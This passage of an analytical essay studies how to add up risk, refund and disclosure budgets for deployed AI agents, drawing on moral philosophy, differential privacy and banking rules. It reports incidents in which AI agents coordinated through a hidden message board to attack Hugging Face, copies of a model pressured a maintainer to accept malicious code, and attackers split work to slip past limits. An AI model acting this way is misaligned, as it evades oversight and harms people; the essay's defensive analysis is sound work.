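Tenenbaum sees no problem with saying that each act in a series can be permissible while the whole series is wrong. In Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to kinds of act, such as killing someone, endangering someone or exposing someone to a trivial risk. The probability of harm helps determine which kind an act belongs to, but does not settle it. Tenenbaum, a self-described terrible shot, might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by shooting at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him.

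A series can also differ in kind from the acts in it. Tenenbaum argues that committing yourself to a series of acts, or adopting a policy, is a further act that may be wrong even if no single act in the series is. Suppose you take your dog to work at a large company where an unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. The colleague would be harmed only if the two of you got stuck in a lift with the dog, so the risk is trivial. If you then become the lift operator and ride up and down with the dog all day, no single ride is riskier than before, but over time the danger to your colleague becomes significant.

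Some series of acts clearly deserve the same verdict as a single act with the same total risk. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is about as likely to hit them as firing one revolver with four bullets (66.5% against 66.7%), and it is just as wrong. But setting up a court system is a different kind of act from convicting one defendant, and the near-certainty that some innocent person will suffer does not automatically rule it out.

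This matches many people's judgments, but it gives an engineer little to compute, because someone has to decide whether a given series is more like the revolvers or the courts. Someone also has to look at the series as a whole. A lift operator who thinks about one ride at a time will never find anything wrong, and an agent that starts every session without memory is always in that position.

### Counting the risk already taken

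The remaining option is to say that whether B is permissible depends on whether the agent does A. If the threshold for the whole sequence is 5%, then once the agent has taken a 4% risk, B is no longer permissible because it would bring the total to 7.84%. The agent could take a further risk of only about 1.04%. Huemer attributes roughly this view to the philosopher Patrick Hawley and thinks it plausible for two acts but not for many.

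Suppose courts set a very cautious standard and punished people only when the chance of innocence was at most 1 in 20,000, which is one-thousandth of a *t* of 5%. If every conviction carried that risk, the chance that at least one punished person was innocent would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction, and the courts would have to stop punishing anyone.

Huemer also asks whose risks should count. If jurors count only their own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence must now be 99% sure of guilt, while a new jury needs to be only 95% sure. If everyone's risks count, each conviction raises the standard of proof for every later trial in the country. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, just because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

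Barrington's *Absolutist AI* nevertheless proposes a rule of this kind. An AI should first estimate how badly each available act would violate its duties on average, for example the expected number of people killed, and then round that figure. It should choose the act with the smallest rounded violation, however much good the others would do, using expected benefit only to break ties.

If the AI rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth, a 4% chance of killing one person (0.04 expected deaths) rounds to zero, so a good enough reason can justify the risk. A single act that carries two such risks has 0.08 expected deaths, which rounds to 0.1, so no benefit can justify it if a safe alternative exists. For one possible death, the rule therefore works like a 5% threshold. It is stricter when more lives are at stake because it rounds the expected harm rather than the probability, so a 4% chance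 of killing a thousand people counts as 40 deaths.

In a footnote, Barrington points out that someone could get around the rule by replacing an act that is certain to kill with *n* acts, each with a 1/*n* chance of killing. The risk of each act might then round to zero.

An agent could do this without bad intent. Suppose a retailer asks its agent to remove 25 old accounts, but a customer still needs exactly one of them and the agent cannot tell which. If each wrongful deletion counts as one violation, deleting all 25 in one call has an expected violation of 1, so the rule forbids it. Deleting a single account has an expected violation of 0.04, which rounds to zero, so the rule allows it. If the agent never learns whether an earlier deletion was a mistake, the chance that the twenty-fifth account is the needed one is still 4%, and the agent deletes them all.

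Barrington suggests making the rounding depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, perhaps by rounding more finely after the first act. The footnote gives no formula, but the simplest is a sum. If *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the expected violations of successive acts, the agent may take the *k*th act only if

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ ≤ *t*.

With *t* = 0.05, the agent may delete one account and must then ask someone about the other 24. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any violation in a sequence planned in advance stays within *t*. (An agent that chooses each act in the light of earlier results needs a more careful stopping rule.)

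The rule now sets a total budget of *t* across acts instead of a threshold for each one. Each act uses up *r*ₖ of that budget, so two identical acts can get different answers depending on what came before. The same formula also handles the marksman's bullets and the agent's tool calls, since one act with an expected violation of 0.08 uses as much of the budget as two acts with 0.04 each.

A budget also blocks a trick with coins from Barrington's earlier thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022). A related rule in the thesis permits an act with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The rule forbids pulling the trigger of a gun with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded. But if you toss 14 coins and pull the trigger only if they all land heads, the chance of killing is about 1 in 16,500, so a sufficiently good cause could justify it. Barrington finds this hard to defend but doubts that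 any absolutist theory can avoid it. The trick is also dangerous across many runs. If 10,000 sessions a day each tossed the coins, the chance of a death on any given day would be about 45%. A shared budget of 1 in 10,000 would allow only the first session to toss them.

A threshold can still give odd results when the agent has a memory. In another of Barrington's cases, Ronnie is aiming a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, many other people will die unless he pulls the trigger. Otherwise, pulling it will only frighten Amber. If Ronnie knew whether the loaded chamber was next, he should not pull the trigger either way, because he would be certain to kill Amber or would scare her for nothing. But if he does not know, and a 1% risk is acceptable, he should pull it. Barrington accepts this result. For developers, it is a warning that an agent can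 sometimes keep its permission to act by not checking the facts. This is another reason to have a component outside the agent set the risk charge, since that component can also require the agent to check.

### One developer, millions of copies

Most of these replies were designed for people, who make a limited number of choices and are responsible for their own. Tarsney's chain of cases, which leads from a single risky act to a certain killing, comes closest to an AI developer's situation. In the first case, someone takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Next, a thousand strangers each do the same, at different times and places and with different people at risk. Someone will almost certainly die (99.996%), but Tarsney sees no reasonable way to permit the first act and forbid these.

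In the next case, one person takes all thousand risks over a lifetime. After that, an alien with a thousand fingers takes them all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. The alien then gets a master button that does the work of all the others, and in the following case only the master button remains. Two more small changes lead to an act that is certain to kill ten people whose names the alien knows. Absolutists have to draw a line somewhere in this sequence. Tarsney thinks the least bad place is where the separate buttons disappear, because many choices become one there.

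Within their own sessions, copies of an AI agent are like the thousand strangers, because each need not know what the others are doing. The developer is much more like someone pressing the master button, because it makes a single choice for all the sessions when it decides whether to release the agent and under what rules. If Tarsney's line is in the right place, the developer has to judge the release by its total risk and cannot defend it by pointing out that every session stays below the threshold.

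The per-person view is easier to defend, but it still allows many people to be harmed. Suppose the retailer's 3.65 million sessions a year come from 365,000 customers with ten sessions each. If each session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly deleting the customer's account, each customer has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it in a year. Many customers might accept that risk. About 36 of them will lose their accounts, and with ten times as many customers about 365 will, although each customer's risk is the same. A per-person limit does not cap the total number of lost accounts, but it is still worth having because it prevents the risk from accumulating on a few people, provided that the retailer keeps a running total of the risk to each affected person.

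On Tenenbaum's view, releasing the agent is a policy, and the retailer must justify it as one. A society can defend having courts, even though they will convict some innocent people, if the courts do enough good, take care to avoid mistakes and offer appeals. The retailer would need a similar defence for 36 wrongful deletions a year, which could include backups that let it restore an account.

One of Huemer's objections to counting past risk is weaker when applied to many copies of one agent. It may be unfair to hold a juror to a higher standard because of what other juries have done, but copies of one agent act for the same company. It is reasonable for one copy to stop because another has used up the risk budget, just as a cashier might stop giving refunds because a colleague has reached the shop's daily limit. The objection would be stronger if the agents worked for rival companies.

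Scale makes the other objection worse. If the retailer took a 5% threshold meant for one act and applied it to a whole year, each session would be allowed a risk of only 1 in 73 million, and the retailer could hardly deploy an agent at all. It has to base the yearly total on how many wrongful deletions it could justify and put right. The yearly limit is then no longer absolute, and the retailer is weighing harms against benefits much as Huemer recommends. It can still give each copy of the agent a strict limit that no benefit overrides, so that a copy with bad goals or bad information cannot justify exceeding it.

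## Choosing what to add up over

A budget limits only the total within the unit it is added up over, so it can fail even when the sums are correct if the unit is wrong. If the retailer caps refunds at $200 a year for each customer account, someone with twenty accounts can collect $4,000 without breaking the cap. If its only cap is $20,000 a day across the whole deployment, one person with enough chat windows can collect the full amount and leave no refunds for other customers that day.

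### Four tests for a unit

A good unit of aggregation passes four tests:

1. *Coverage*: the unit contains all the actions that contribute to the same harm.
2. *Attribution*: whoever keeps the ledger can reliably tell which unit an action belongs to.
3. *Scarcity*: nobody can cheaply create more units and get a fresh budget with each one.
4. *Control*: someone has the authority and the practical means to stop further actions in the unit.

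How hard a unit must be to create depends on the size of its budget. If each unit has a budget *b* and one person can obtain *m* units, the limit guarantees only that this person stays within *mb*. That person has a reason to keep creating units as long as each new one costs less than its budget is worth. A new email address costs almost nothing, so even a $50 budget per address invites abuse. Verified bank accounts are harder to abuse this way because they take time to open and leave a trail.

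A larger unit usually covers more of the harm. But it may be harder to work out which actions belong to it, and stopping it affects more people.

### Tool calls, sessions, tasks and copies

Applying the limit to each *tool call* works well for attribution and control, because a safeguard can inspect the request and block it. It fails on coverage and scarcity, because an agent that deletes two accounts in two calls gets a separate budget for each. A per-call limit suits only harms that one call can complete, such as revealing a password.

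An operator can easily end a *session*, which is enough to cap the computing bill of an agent stuck in a loop, but a caller can start another. Harm can also pass from one session to the next. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that data an agent stores in one session can appear to a different user in another. Even within a session, a simple count of actions is weak if it ignores whose request each action serves, because an attacker's planted instruction can use up the allowance first, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows.

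A *task* is a piece of work with one goal, and it may take several sessions and several agents. Adding up over the task would have covered the payroll leak described earlier, in which three agents each did a harmless part. But a task begins and ends wherever someone says it does. "Remove the old accounts" can be one task or twenty-five, and an attacker can divide the work on purpose, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. Attributing work to a task also takes effort, because every helper must carry a task identifier that it cannot change, and all the helpers must draw on one budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their spending budgets. It documents 11 incidents in which an agent hands work to several sub-agents at once and they compete for the same money.

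An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own credentials and perhaps its own memory. An operator can shut down a faulty copy without touching the others, so a cap on each copy limits the damage from one malfunction. It does little to limit the total across copies, as in Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, and an agent that can start helpers can get more budget by doing so. Credentials do not always identify the copy using them. In one incident that Anderson recounts, agents used accounts that other agents had created.

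### Accounts, principals, victims and deployments

A *user account* works well for ordinary customers who log in, and a company can suspend it. It works less well when one person holds many accounts or many people share one. How hard it is to get more accounts depends on what the company asks for at registration.

A *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is billed for its costs. The retailer is the principal of its own customer-service agent. The company that supplies the underlying model has many principals, and the retailer may hold several accounts with it. A total over the principal covers all of those accounts and every agent that uses them, so splitting the work among them does not avoid the limit. New principals are also hard to create, although some people use shell companies or stolen identities. The weakness of this approach is that the supplier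 has to find out which accounts belong to the same principal.

A total over the *affected person or object* counts what happens to someone or something, whoever causes it. This is the best unit for disclosures, because a caller who opens another account still counts towards the same victim's total. That protection weakens if the retailer accidentally keeps two records for one customer and gives each its own budget. Attribution is easy when an action names a record, but hard when it affects people whom nobody has listed, such as a partner who lives at the disclosed address. Differential privacy also depends on attribution. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, describes a framework that needs a column in the data stating who owns each row. The owner can be a user, a device or an organisation, and the software works the same way with any of them, so whoever fills in that column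 decides whom the guarantee protects.

The *whole deployment* contains everything the operator's agent does, so attributing actions to it is trivial. The deployment stays scarce as a unit if new versions and parallel deployments draw on the same budget. Limits on money and on the total number of people harmed need a unit this large. But a deployment-wide total doesn't show how concentrated the harm is. The retailer could stay within a limit of 1,000 disclosed fields a day by revealing one field about each of 1,000 customers, or all ten fields about each of 100. Stopping the deployment also cuts off every customer, so an attacker can shut down the service by using up the budget.

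| Unit | Coverage | Attribution | Scarcity | Control | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Harm that one call can complete |
| Session | Poor for harm that spans runs | Good | Poor | Good | Runaway costs within a run |
| Task | Fair | Good only if every helper carries its identifier | Poor | Fair | Work shared among agents |
| Agent instance | Poor | Good unless agents share credentials | Poor if software can start copies | Good | Damage by one faulty copy |
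| User account | Fair | Good if users log in | Depends on registration | Good | Overuse by an ordinary customer |
| Principal | Good | Hard | Fairly good | Good within one supplier | Deliberate splitting |
| Affected person or object | Good for harm to that person or object | Good if the action names a record | Good | Good for records the operator holds | Disclosure and repeated risk |
| Whole deployment | Good for totals | Good | Good if versions share a budget | Good, but stops everyone | Money and number of people harmed |

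### What differential privacy says about units

Statisticians met the same choice when they began to limit how much published figures reveal about individuals. *Differential privacy* guarantees that one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. A calculation *M* that includes some randomness satisfies it if

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

for every set of outputs *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that are *neighbours*. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. In the basic version, two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single person's data and the other does not. A designer can define neighbours differently, however, and the formula protects only against whatever distinguishes one neighbour from the other.

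The main official guidance in the United States is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised it in March 2025, after changes meant to make the public draft clearer, Quality Digest reported. In that draft, NIST (2023) calls the choice of what to add up over the "unit of privacy" and considers it in many ways more important in practice than *ε*.

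The draft's example is a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Someone who knows what everyone else bought wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200. Under *event-level* privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by one purchase. That hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but it may not hide a habit of buying many. Under *user-level* privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by everything one customer bought, so the guarantee covers the difference between 29 lattes and 201. Event-level protection for taxi records can likewise hide one trip and still reveal where a regular passenger lives.

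A rule called *group privacy* gives the size of the gap. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard result that a guarantee that holds with *ε* for one unit holds with *kε* for *k* units together. At *ε* = 0.1, one purchase can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.11. Going from 29 lattes to 201 takes 172 purchases, which raises the bound to *e*^17.2, or about 30 million. The real leak may be smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

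The same formula applies to groups of people. If each person has a guarantee of 0.1, a household of five has one of 0.5, which allows a factor of 1.65. A family could therefore lose more privacy than any one member's total suggests, for example if the data concern an inherited disease.

One way to move from event-level to user-level privacy is to cap each person's contribution, say by keeping only their first *k* purchases, and add enough random noise to hide all *k*. NIST's draft warns that a cap that resets daily does not protect a person's activity across many days, and it recommends user-level privacy as the safest default. For the retailer's agent, a budget for each customer's record is closer to user-level protection than a rule about each disclosure, which resembles event-level protection.

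### When totals for different people do not add up

Suppose the retailer publishes two statistics, with separate random noise in each: one for its northern customers with *ε* = 0.3, and one for its southern customers with *ε* = 0.5. Removing one northern customer from the data changes the probabilities for the northern statistic by a factor of at most *e*^0.3 and leaves those for the southern statistic the same. The probability of a given pair of results is the product of the two, so it also changes by a factor of at most *e*^0.3. For a southern customer, the factor is at most *e*^0.5, so no customer's loss exceeds 0.5, the larger of the two *ε* values.

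If both statistics covered every customer, one person's data could affect both. The factors would then multiply to *e*^0.8, so the total loss would be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Specialists call this *sequential composition*. They call the first case, where no one's data go into both statistics, *parallel composition*, even if the releases happen at different times.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that the maximum rule can fail when neighbours differ by a *changed* record instead of an added or removed one. A changed record can move from the northern group to the southern one, which affects both statistics. For example, changing one customer's details does not alter the total number of customers, so under this definition a program that publishes the exact total reveals nothing. But if the retailer runs the program separately on the north and the south, the two exact counts can reveal that a customer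 has moved. A similar problem arises when one person has two accounts, because data that seem to be about two people are about one.

The maximum also measures only the most that any one person has lost. If the retailer reveals one field about each of 100,000 customers, the maximum is one field. Like the per-person risk limits discussed earlier, it does not cap the number of people affected. Dollars paid to different customers, however, always add up.

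### A disclosure budget for each file

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a disclosure budget of this kind built for agents. The system lets a powerful model in the cloud plan work on private files without reading them. A program on the user's computer replaces each file with a short description of its type, role, tags and links to other files. The cloud model plans from these descriptions, and local software carries out the plan.

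The descriptions contain no names, passwords or quotations, but several details together can still identify a file. In one experiment, an attacker who knew what 15 candidate files looked like tried to pick the one that matched a description. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time when given the file's type, 78.6% when also given its role (such as "payment service"), and 94.1% when given the full set of details, compared with 6.6% for random guessing.

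PlanTwin therefore keeps a running total for each object, which is usually a file. Revealing its type costs 0.5 points, its role 2 and a link to another object 3. Repeating a detail costs nothing, because the planner already has it. Before each release, a local gatekeeper checks whether

*B*(*o*) + *Δ*(*o*) ≤ *τ*(*o*),

where *B*(*o*) is the total already charged to object *o*, *Δ*(*o*) is the cost of the new details and *τ*(*o*) is the object's budget. If the sum is too large, the gatekeeper withholds them.

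Yu and colleagues compared two ways of running 58 tasks. When every task started with fresh budgets, the tasks used 61% of the available budget on average. When the totals carried over from task to task, use reached 100%, and the gatekeeper excluded eight objects entirely. Average plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. It fell much more on coding tasks, from 0.753 to 0.520, and on data-processing tasks, from 1.000 to 0.833, because these tasks kept returning to the same files. A per-object budget restricts such work more than work that moves on to new objects. Quality rose in some other areas, including security incidents, where the planner could use what earlier tasks had revealed.

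The object does well on all four tests here. The local program can tell which file each detail describes, the cloud model cannot create a new file to get more budget, and the gatekeeper can withhold the next detail. The weights assigned to the details are rough, though, and Yu and colleagues do not present them as a full measure of information. They also ran the matching attack without budgets, so their experiment is better evidence that a limit is needed than that this one works.

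PlanTwin defines overall leakage as the highest total for any one object, so a project with 500 heavily exposed files counts as having leaked no more than a project with one. Yet Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of links among many files can reveal what a company is building or how it is organised. To limit that harm, the system would also need a total for the whole project.

### Harms that show only in larger units

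Anthropic's monitoring of Claude gives evidence that small units can miss abuse. Claude has been able to operate a computer since October 2024. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a *click farm*, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that reveals the difference. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The system then combines up to several hundred summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern, with references that let a human check the original interactions.

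For a click farm run from one login, the right unit to add up over is the user account. Staff who checked the individual summaries judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The quality of the combined reports is harder to measure, although Sumers and colleagues found them reliable in practice. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they had found was a limited amount of advertising spam. The method is better at finding harm than at capping it, because the reports are written after the clicks and don't assign each click a fixed amount to count towards a limit.

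*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a second Anthropic system, which groups similar conversations from many accounts. It found a large cluster of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic could easily have missed this by adding up each account's requests separately, if each account asked for only a little. Whoever controlled the accounts was responsible for the harm, so the principal was the right unit to add up over.

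Clio also helped uncover several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Here the first sign of trouble came from each account's own traffic. But a budget meant for one person works poorly for an account with many hidden users, because it would treat them all as one.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 that Anderson collects for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on interactions among AI systems, point to larger units still:

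- **The GTG-1002 espionage campaign.** The harmless-looking subtasks belonged to one operation, so a total over the principal would have brought them together, provided that Anthropic could link the group's activity.
- **The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.** The agents ran in an evaluation and coordinated through a hidden message board, and some justified continuing by pointing out that others were doing the same. The relevant unit was the whole deployment, including the channels the agents shared.
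- **The pressure on an open-source maintainer.** In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the volunteer to accept malicious code and coordinated across test runs. A record of everything sent to that one person would have shown the pressure, while the coordination showed only across the whole series of runs.

Monitoring each run might have worked in some of these cases. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring during the evaluations that led to the attack. The agents that found the message board may also have been looking for ways to cheat already, so it is unclear how much the group changed their behaviour. But OpenAI once cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents set it up again. Stopping or resetting one agent at a time would not have removed what they shared.

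### A precedent from banking

US banks already add up customers' actions by person. Regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act require a bank to report cash transactions above a threshold, long set at $10,000. To stop customers from avoiding a report by making several smaller deposits, the rules treat multiple transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than the threshold in one business day. The bank must total deposits and withdrawals separately, across all its domestic branches.

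Suppose a woman deposits $6,000 in cash at one bank branch in the morning, and her brother deposits $5,000 for her at another that afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are for her, it must report $11,000. The reporting threshold applies to her total, not separately to each teller, branch or depositor.

The rule handles coverage by adding up transactions for the person who benefits, and it handles attribution by requiring the bank to act only on what it knows. Scarcity is its weak point, because a customer can spread deposits over several days or several banks. Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, a practice called *structuring*. The threat of prosecution may deter people, including an AI agent's operator, but it doesn't deter an agent that splits a payment because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The rule also requires the bank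 only to report the transactions, not to refuse them, so an operator who wants a hard limit needs something stronger.

### Keeping accounts over several units

One action can contribute to different harms, and the best unit for one harm may be useless for another, so an operator can count the same action toward several nested totals. A $50 refund adds $50 to the customer's total and $50 to the deployment's, and the agent pays it only if both totals stay within their limits. *Agent libOS (2026)* similarly counts what each process uses against that process and every process above it.

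The operator can calculate whether both accounts are worth keeping. Let *b* be the budget of each smaller unit, *m* the maximum number of those units, and *B* the budget of the larger unit over the same period. The smaller budget adds protection only if *b* < *B*. The larger one does so only if *mb* > *B*, because otherwise the smaller budgets already keep the total within *B*.

The retailer has 365,000 customers. At $200 a year each, they could collect $73 million, while a budget of $20,000 a day allows only $7.3 million a year, so both limits matter. If the retailer lowered the customer limit to $20 a year, the customers together could not exceed $7.3 million, and a separate yearly total would add nothing, though the daily limit could still help on a bad day. This holds only if *m* is 365,000. If anyone can easily open new accounts, the customer limit no longer caps the total, and only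 the larger budget does.

Disclosures need a different set of totals. The budget for each customer's record stops callers from assembling all ten fields about one person, but it doesn't stop a caller from collecting one field about each of 50,000 people, perhaps to build a mailing list for fraud. A total for each caller would catch that, and a total for the deployment would catch many callers doing it together. For wrongful deletions, the retailer needs to track the running risk to each customer and the expected number overall.

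Every extra account can also block legitimate work, so it should exist only if it limits a harm that the others miss. When attribution is uncertain, it is better to review a high total than to block someone automatically. With Clio, for example, Anthropic does not take automated action solely because a conversation falls into a suspicious cluster, since that could punish people who have done nothing wrong.

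### What linking accounts costs in privacy

To add up over principals, a company must work out which accounts belong to the same person. It might compare payment cards, addresses, devices or patterns of use. This creates a profile that customers may not expect. The matching can also be wrong. A family that shares a card and an address may look like one principal, so one member's refunds use up another's allowance.

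Clio illustrates how privacy and enforcement conflict. For ordinary research, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations and removes summaries that contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no published group contained private data. But an investigator may need to see small groups and identify accounts. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and limits access to a small number of authorised staff, who can trace results back to individual accounts. The analysis excludes some customers whose agreements forbid data retention, which protects their privacy but makes any total over the whole deployment incomplete.

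Operators can collect less extra data by adding up over units that they already have to record. To limit refunds, the retailer can start with a total for each order, since it already records order numbers and a refund should never exceed the price paid. To track disclosures, it can store a list of the fields already revealed about each customer with that customer's record. The list needs only the names of the fields, not their contents, and the retailer doesn't have to identify callers to keep it. The retailer then needs to link requests from the same caller only to catch callers who collect a little about many people. It can keep the data that links those requests for a shorter time and show it to fewer staff.

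When many companies hold a person's data, no single company can keep a complete total of what has been disclosed about that person. Similarly, Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio cannot reliably detect misuse that someone spreads over several companies' models. Banks, shops and AI suppliers could pool their records, but this would create a detailed history of the dealings of the people they were trying to protect. Without such a pool, the retailer does not know what a caller has already learned elsewhere, so it should set its disclosure budget assuming the caller already has several fields and needs only one or two more.

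## Calculating the total from the parts

Once the retailer has chosen which sessions to count together, it has to calculate the total from what it knows about each one. It can simply add up refunds. Disclosures and risks are harder to total, because some guarantees about single sessions imply nothing about all of them together. Differential privacy is the best-developed theory of guarantees that do combine, but only some of its arithmetic applies to financial losses and injuries.

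### Two safe tables that reveal a diagnosis

*K-anonymity* is a popular way to protect a published table of personal records. The publisher makes details such as age and zip code less precise until each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those details. The sensitive entry, such as a diagnosis, stays exact.

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example with two hospitals in one city. Alice is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and has recently visited both. In the first hospital's table, where *k* is 4, she could be any of four patients, who have AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection. In the second hospital's table, where *k* is 6, she could be any of six patients, who have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Her employer, who knows her age, zip code and visits, compares the two lists and learns that she has AIDS,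 because it is the only condition on both.

Each hospital followed its own rule, but no formula combines a *k* of 4 and a *k* of 6 into a guarantee for the two releases together. A larger *k* would make such a match less likely, but no value of *k* rules it out. When Ganta and colleagues tried the attack on two census databases, k-anonymity and two refinements of it all proved vulnerable. They do not call this a flaw in the methods, whose designers never meant them for independent releases about the same people.

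The problem matters to statistical agencies, which publish data about the same population year after year. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) finds that no known measure of *absolute* disclosure risk composes. An agency that relies on such a measure might have to cancel a planned publication because of how it interacts with earlier ones, even though each looked safe by itself.

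### Why privacy losses add

Differential privacy composes because it limits a ratio of probabilities, and ratios multiply. Take two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′, one with a person's data and one without. If a program *M* produces the output *y*, its *privacy loss* is

ln [ P(*M*(*D*) = *y*) / P(*M*(*D*′) = *y*) ].

The loss is positive when the output is more likely under *D* than under *D*′, and negative when it is less likely. The guarantee with parameter *ε* keeps the loss between −*ε* and *ε* for every output.

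Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer who pays for health insurance and regularly receives a count of employees in treatment for cancer. If the count rises by one on the day you join, your employer can guess why. To prevent this, the insurer can add fresh random noise to each count. Since the noise in each count is independent, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add, as with two statistics about the same customers. So *k* releases with parameters *ε*₁, …, *ε*ₖ have a total loss of at most

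*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₖ.

This is sequential composition, or *basic composition*. It needs independent noise, which the publisher controls, but it assumes nothing about what the attacker already knows. It also holds when the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016, *Privacy Odometers and Filters*).

A common variant, written (*ε*, *δ*), adds a small allowance to the definition:

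P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*.

Steinke describes *δ* as a failure probability and suggests setting it to at most one in a million. It has to be tiny because the definition permits a program that publishes someone's entire record with probability *δ*. Under basic composition the *δ*s add up too, much as separate chances of failure do in Boole's inequality.

The total privacy loss depends on how many times the agent adds fresh noise, not on how many messages it sends. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a health agent that sends a user's blood glucose reading to two services. If the agent adds new noise each time, the total loss can reach 2*ε*, because anyone who obtains both numbers can combine them into a better estimate. If it adds noise once, stores the result and sends the same number to both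 services, the total stays at *ε* because the second copy contains no new information.

In their simulations with fresh noise for each request, an attacker's average error in reconstructing the private values fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after sixteen. When the agent reused stored noisy values, further requests did not help the attacker. The same distinction applies to values that the agent calculates from others. A body mass index calculated from the noisy height and weight adds no privacy loss, but one calculated from the true height and weight is another release, even if the agent then adds noise to it. An agent without memory can't reuse the noisy values unless something else stores them.

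### When the total is less than the sum

Basic composition assumes that every release loses as much privacy as it can, always in the same direction, which almost never happens over a long series.

Suppose a program uses *randomised response* to report a secret yes-or-no fact about you. It reports the truth with probability *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*) and the opposite otherwise. With *ε* = 0.1, it tells the truth 52.5% of the time. Each true report has a privacy loss of +0.1 and each false report −0.1, because a false report is evidence for the wrong answer. The average loss per report is 0.005. Over 100 reports, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches 10 only if all 100 reports are true, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^28.

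Randomised response is also the worst case. Rogers and colleagues cite a proof that, for any two neighbouring datasets, someone could reproduce the output of any program with the same *ε* by processing a randomised response. So no such program can reveal more than randomised response does about which dataset is real.

*Advanced composition* uses this cancellation. It ignores a set of unlikely outcomes with total probability *δ*′ and gives a smaller bound on the rest. For *k* uses of programs that each satisfy the guarantee with the same *ε*, the total is

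*ε*(*e*^*ε* − 1)*k* + *ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*′)).

The first term allows for the average loss, and the second for random fluctuation around it. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give a tighter version that divides the first term by *e*^*ε* + 1, which roughly halves it when *ε* is small. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ*′ = 10^−6, the three rules give:

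| Uses | Basic | Advanced | Advanced, tighter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |

For 10 uses, the basic rule is better because the allowance for fluctuation exceeds the largest possible loss. The first advanced formula becomes better at 35 uses. All three bounds are valid, so a publisher can calculate each and use the smallest, as long as it fixes *ε* and the number of uses beforehand.

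A total of 10 allows one person's data to change a probability by a factor of 22,000, while a total of 6.3 allows a factor of about 550. The saving is limited, however, because the average loss grows in proportion to *k*, while the fluctuation grows only with the square root of *k*. By 10,000 uses, the average loss makes up almost half of the tighter total.

### Money and injuries do not cancel

Applying the advanced rule directly to harm would be a serious mistake. If each of 100 sessions loses ten cents, the retailer has lost $10, not $6.30. Privacy losses cancel because some outputs mislead the attacker, but harms do not cancel this way. A session in which the agent refunds nothing does not recover an earlier refund, and treating one customer well does not undo an injury to another.

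Even under differential privacy's advanced rule, the probabilities of catastrophic failure add in full. If each of *k* programs has its own failure probability *δ*, the total *δ* is *kδ* + *δ*′. An unauthorised deletion is more like this kind of failure than like a small privacy loss.

The method of separating an average from the fluctuation around it does carry over. The bound below is an inference from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result in probability, and not a theorem from the privacy literature. The inequality applies to *martingales*, which are running totals whose next change is zero on average, whatever has happened so far, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

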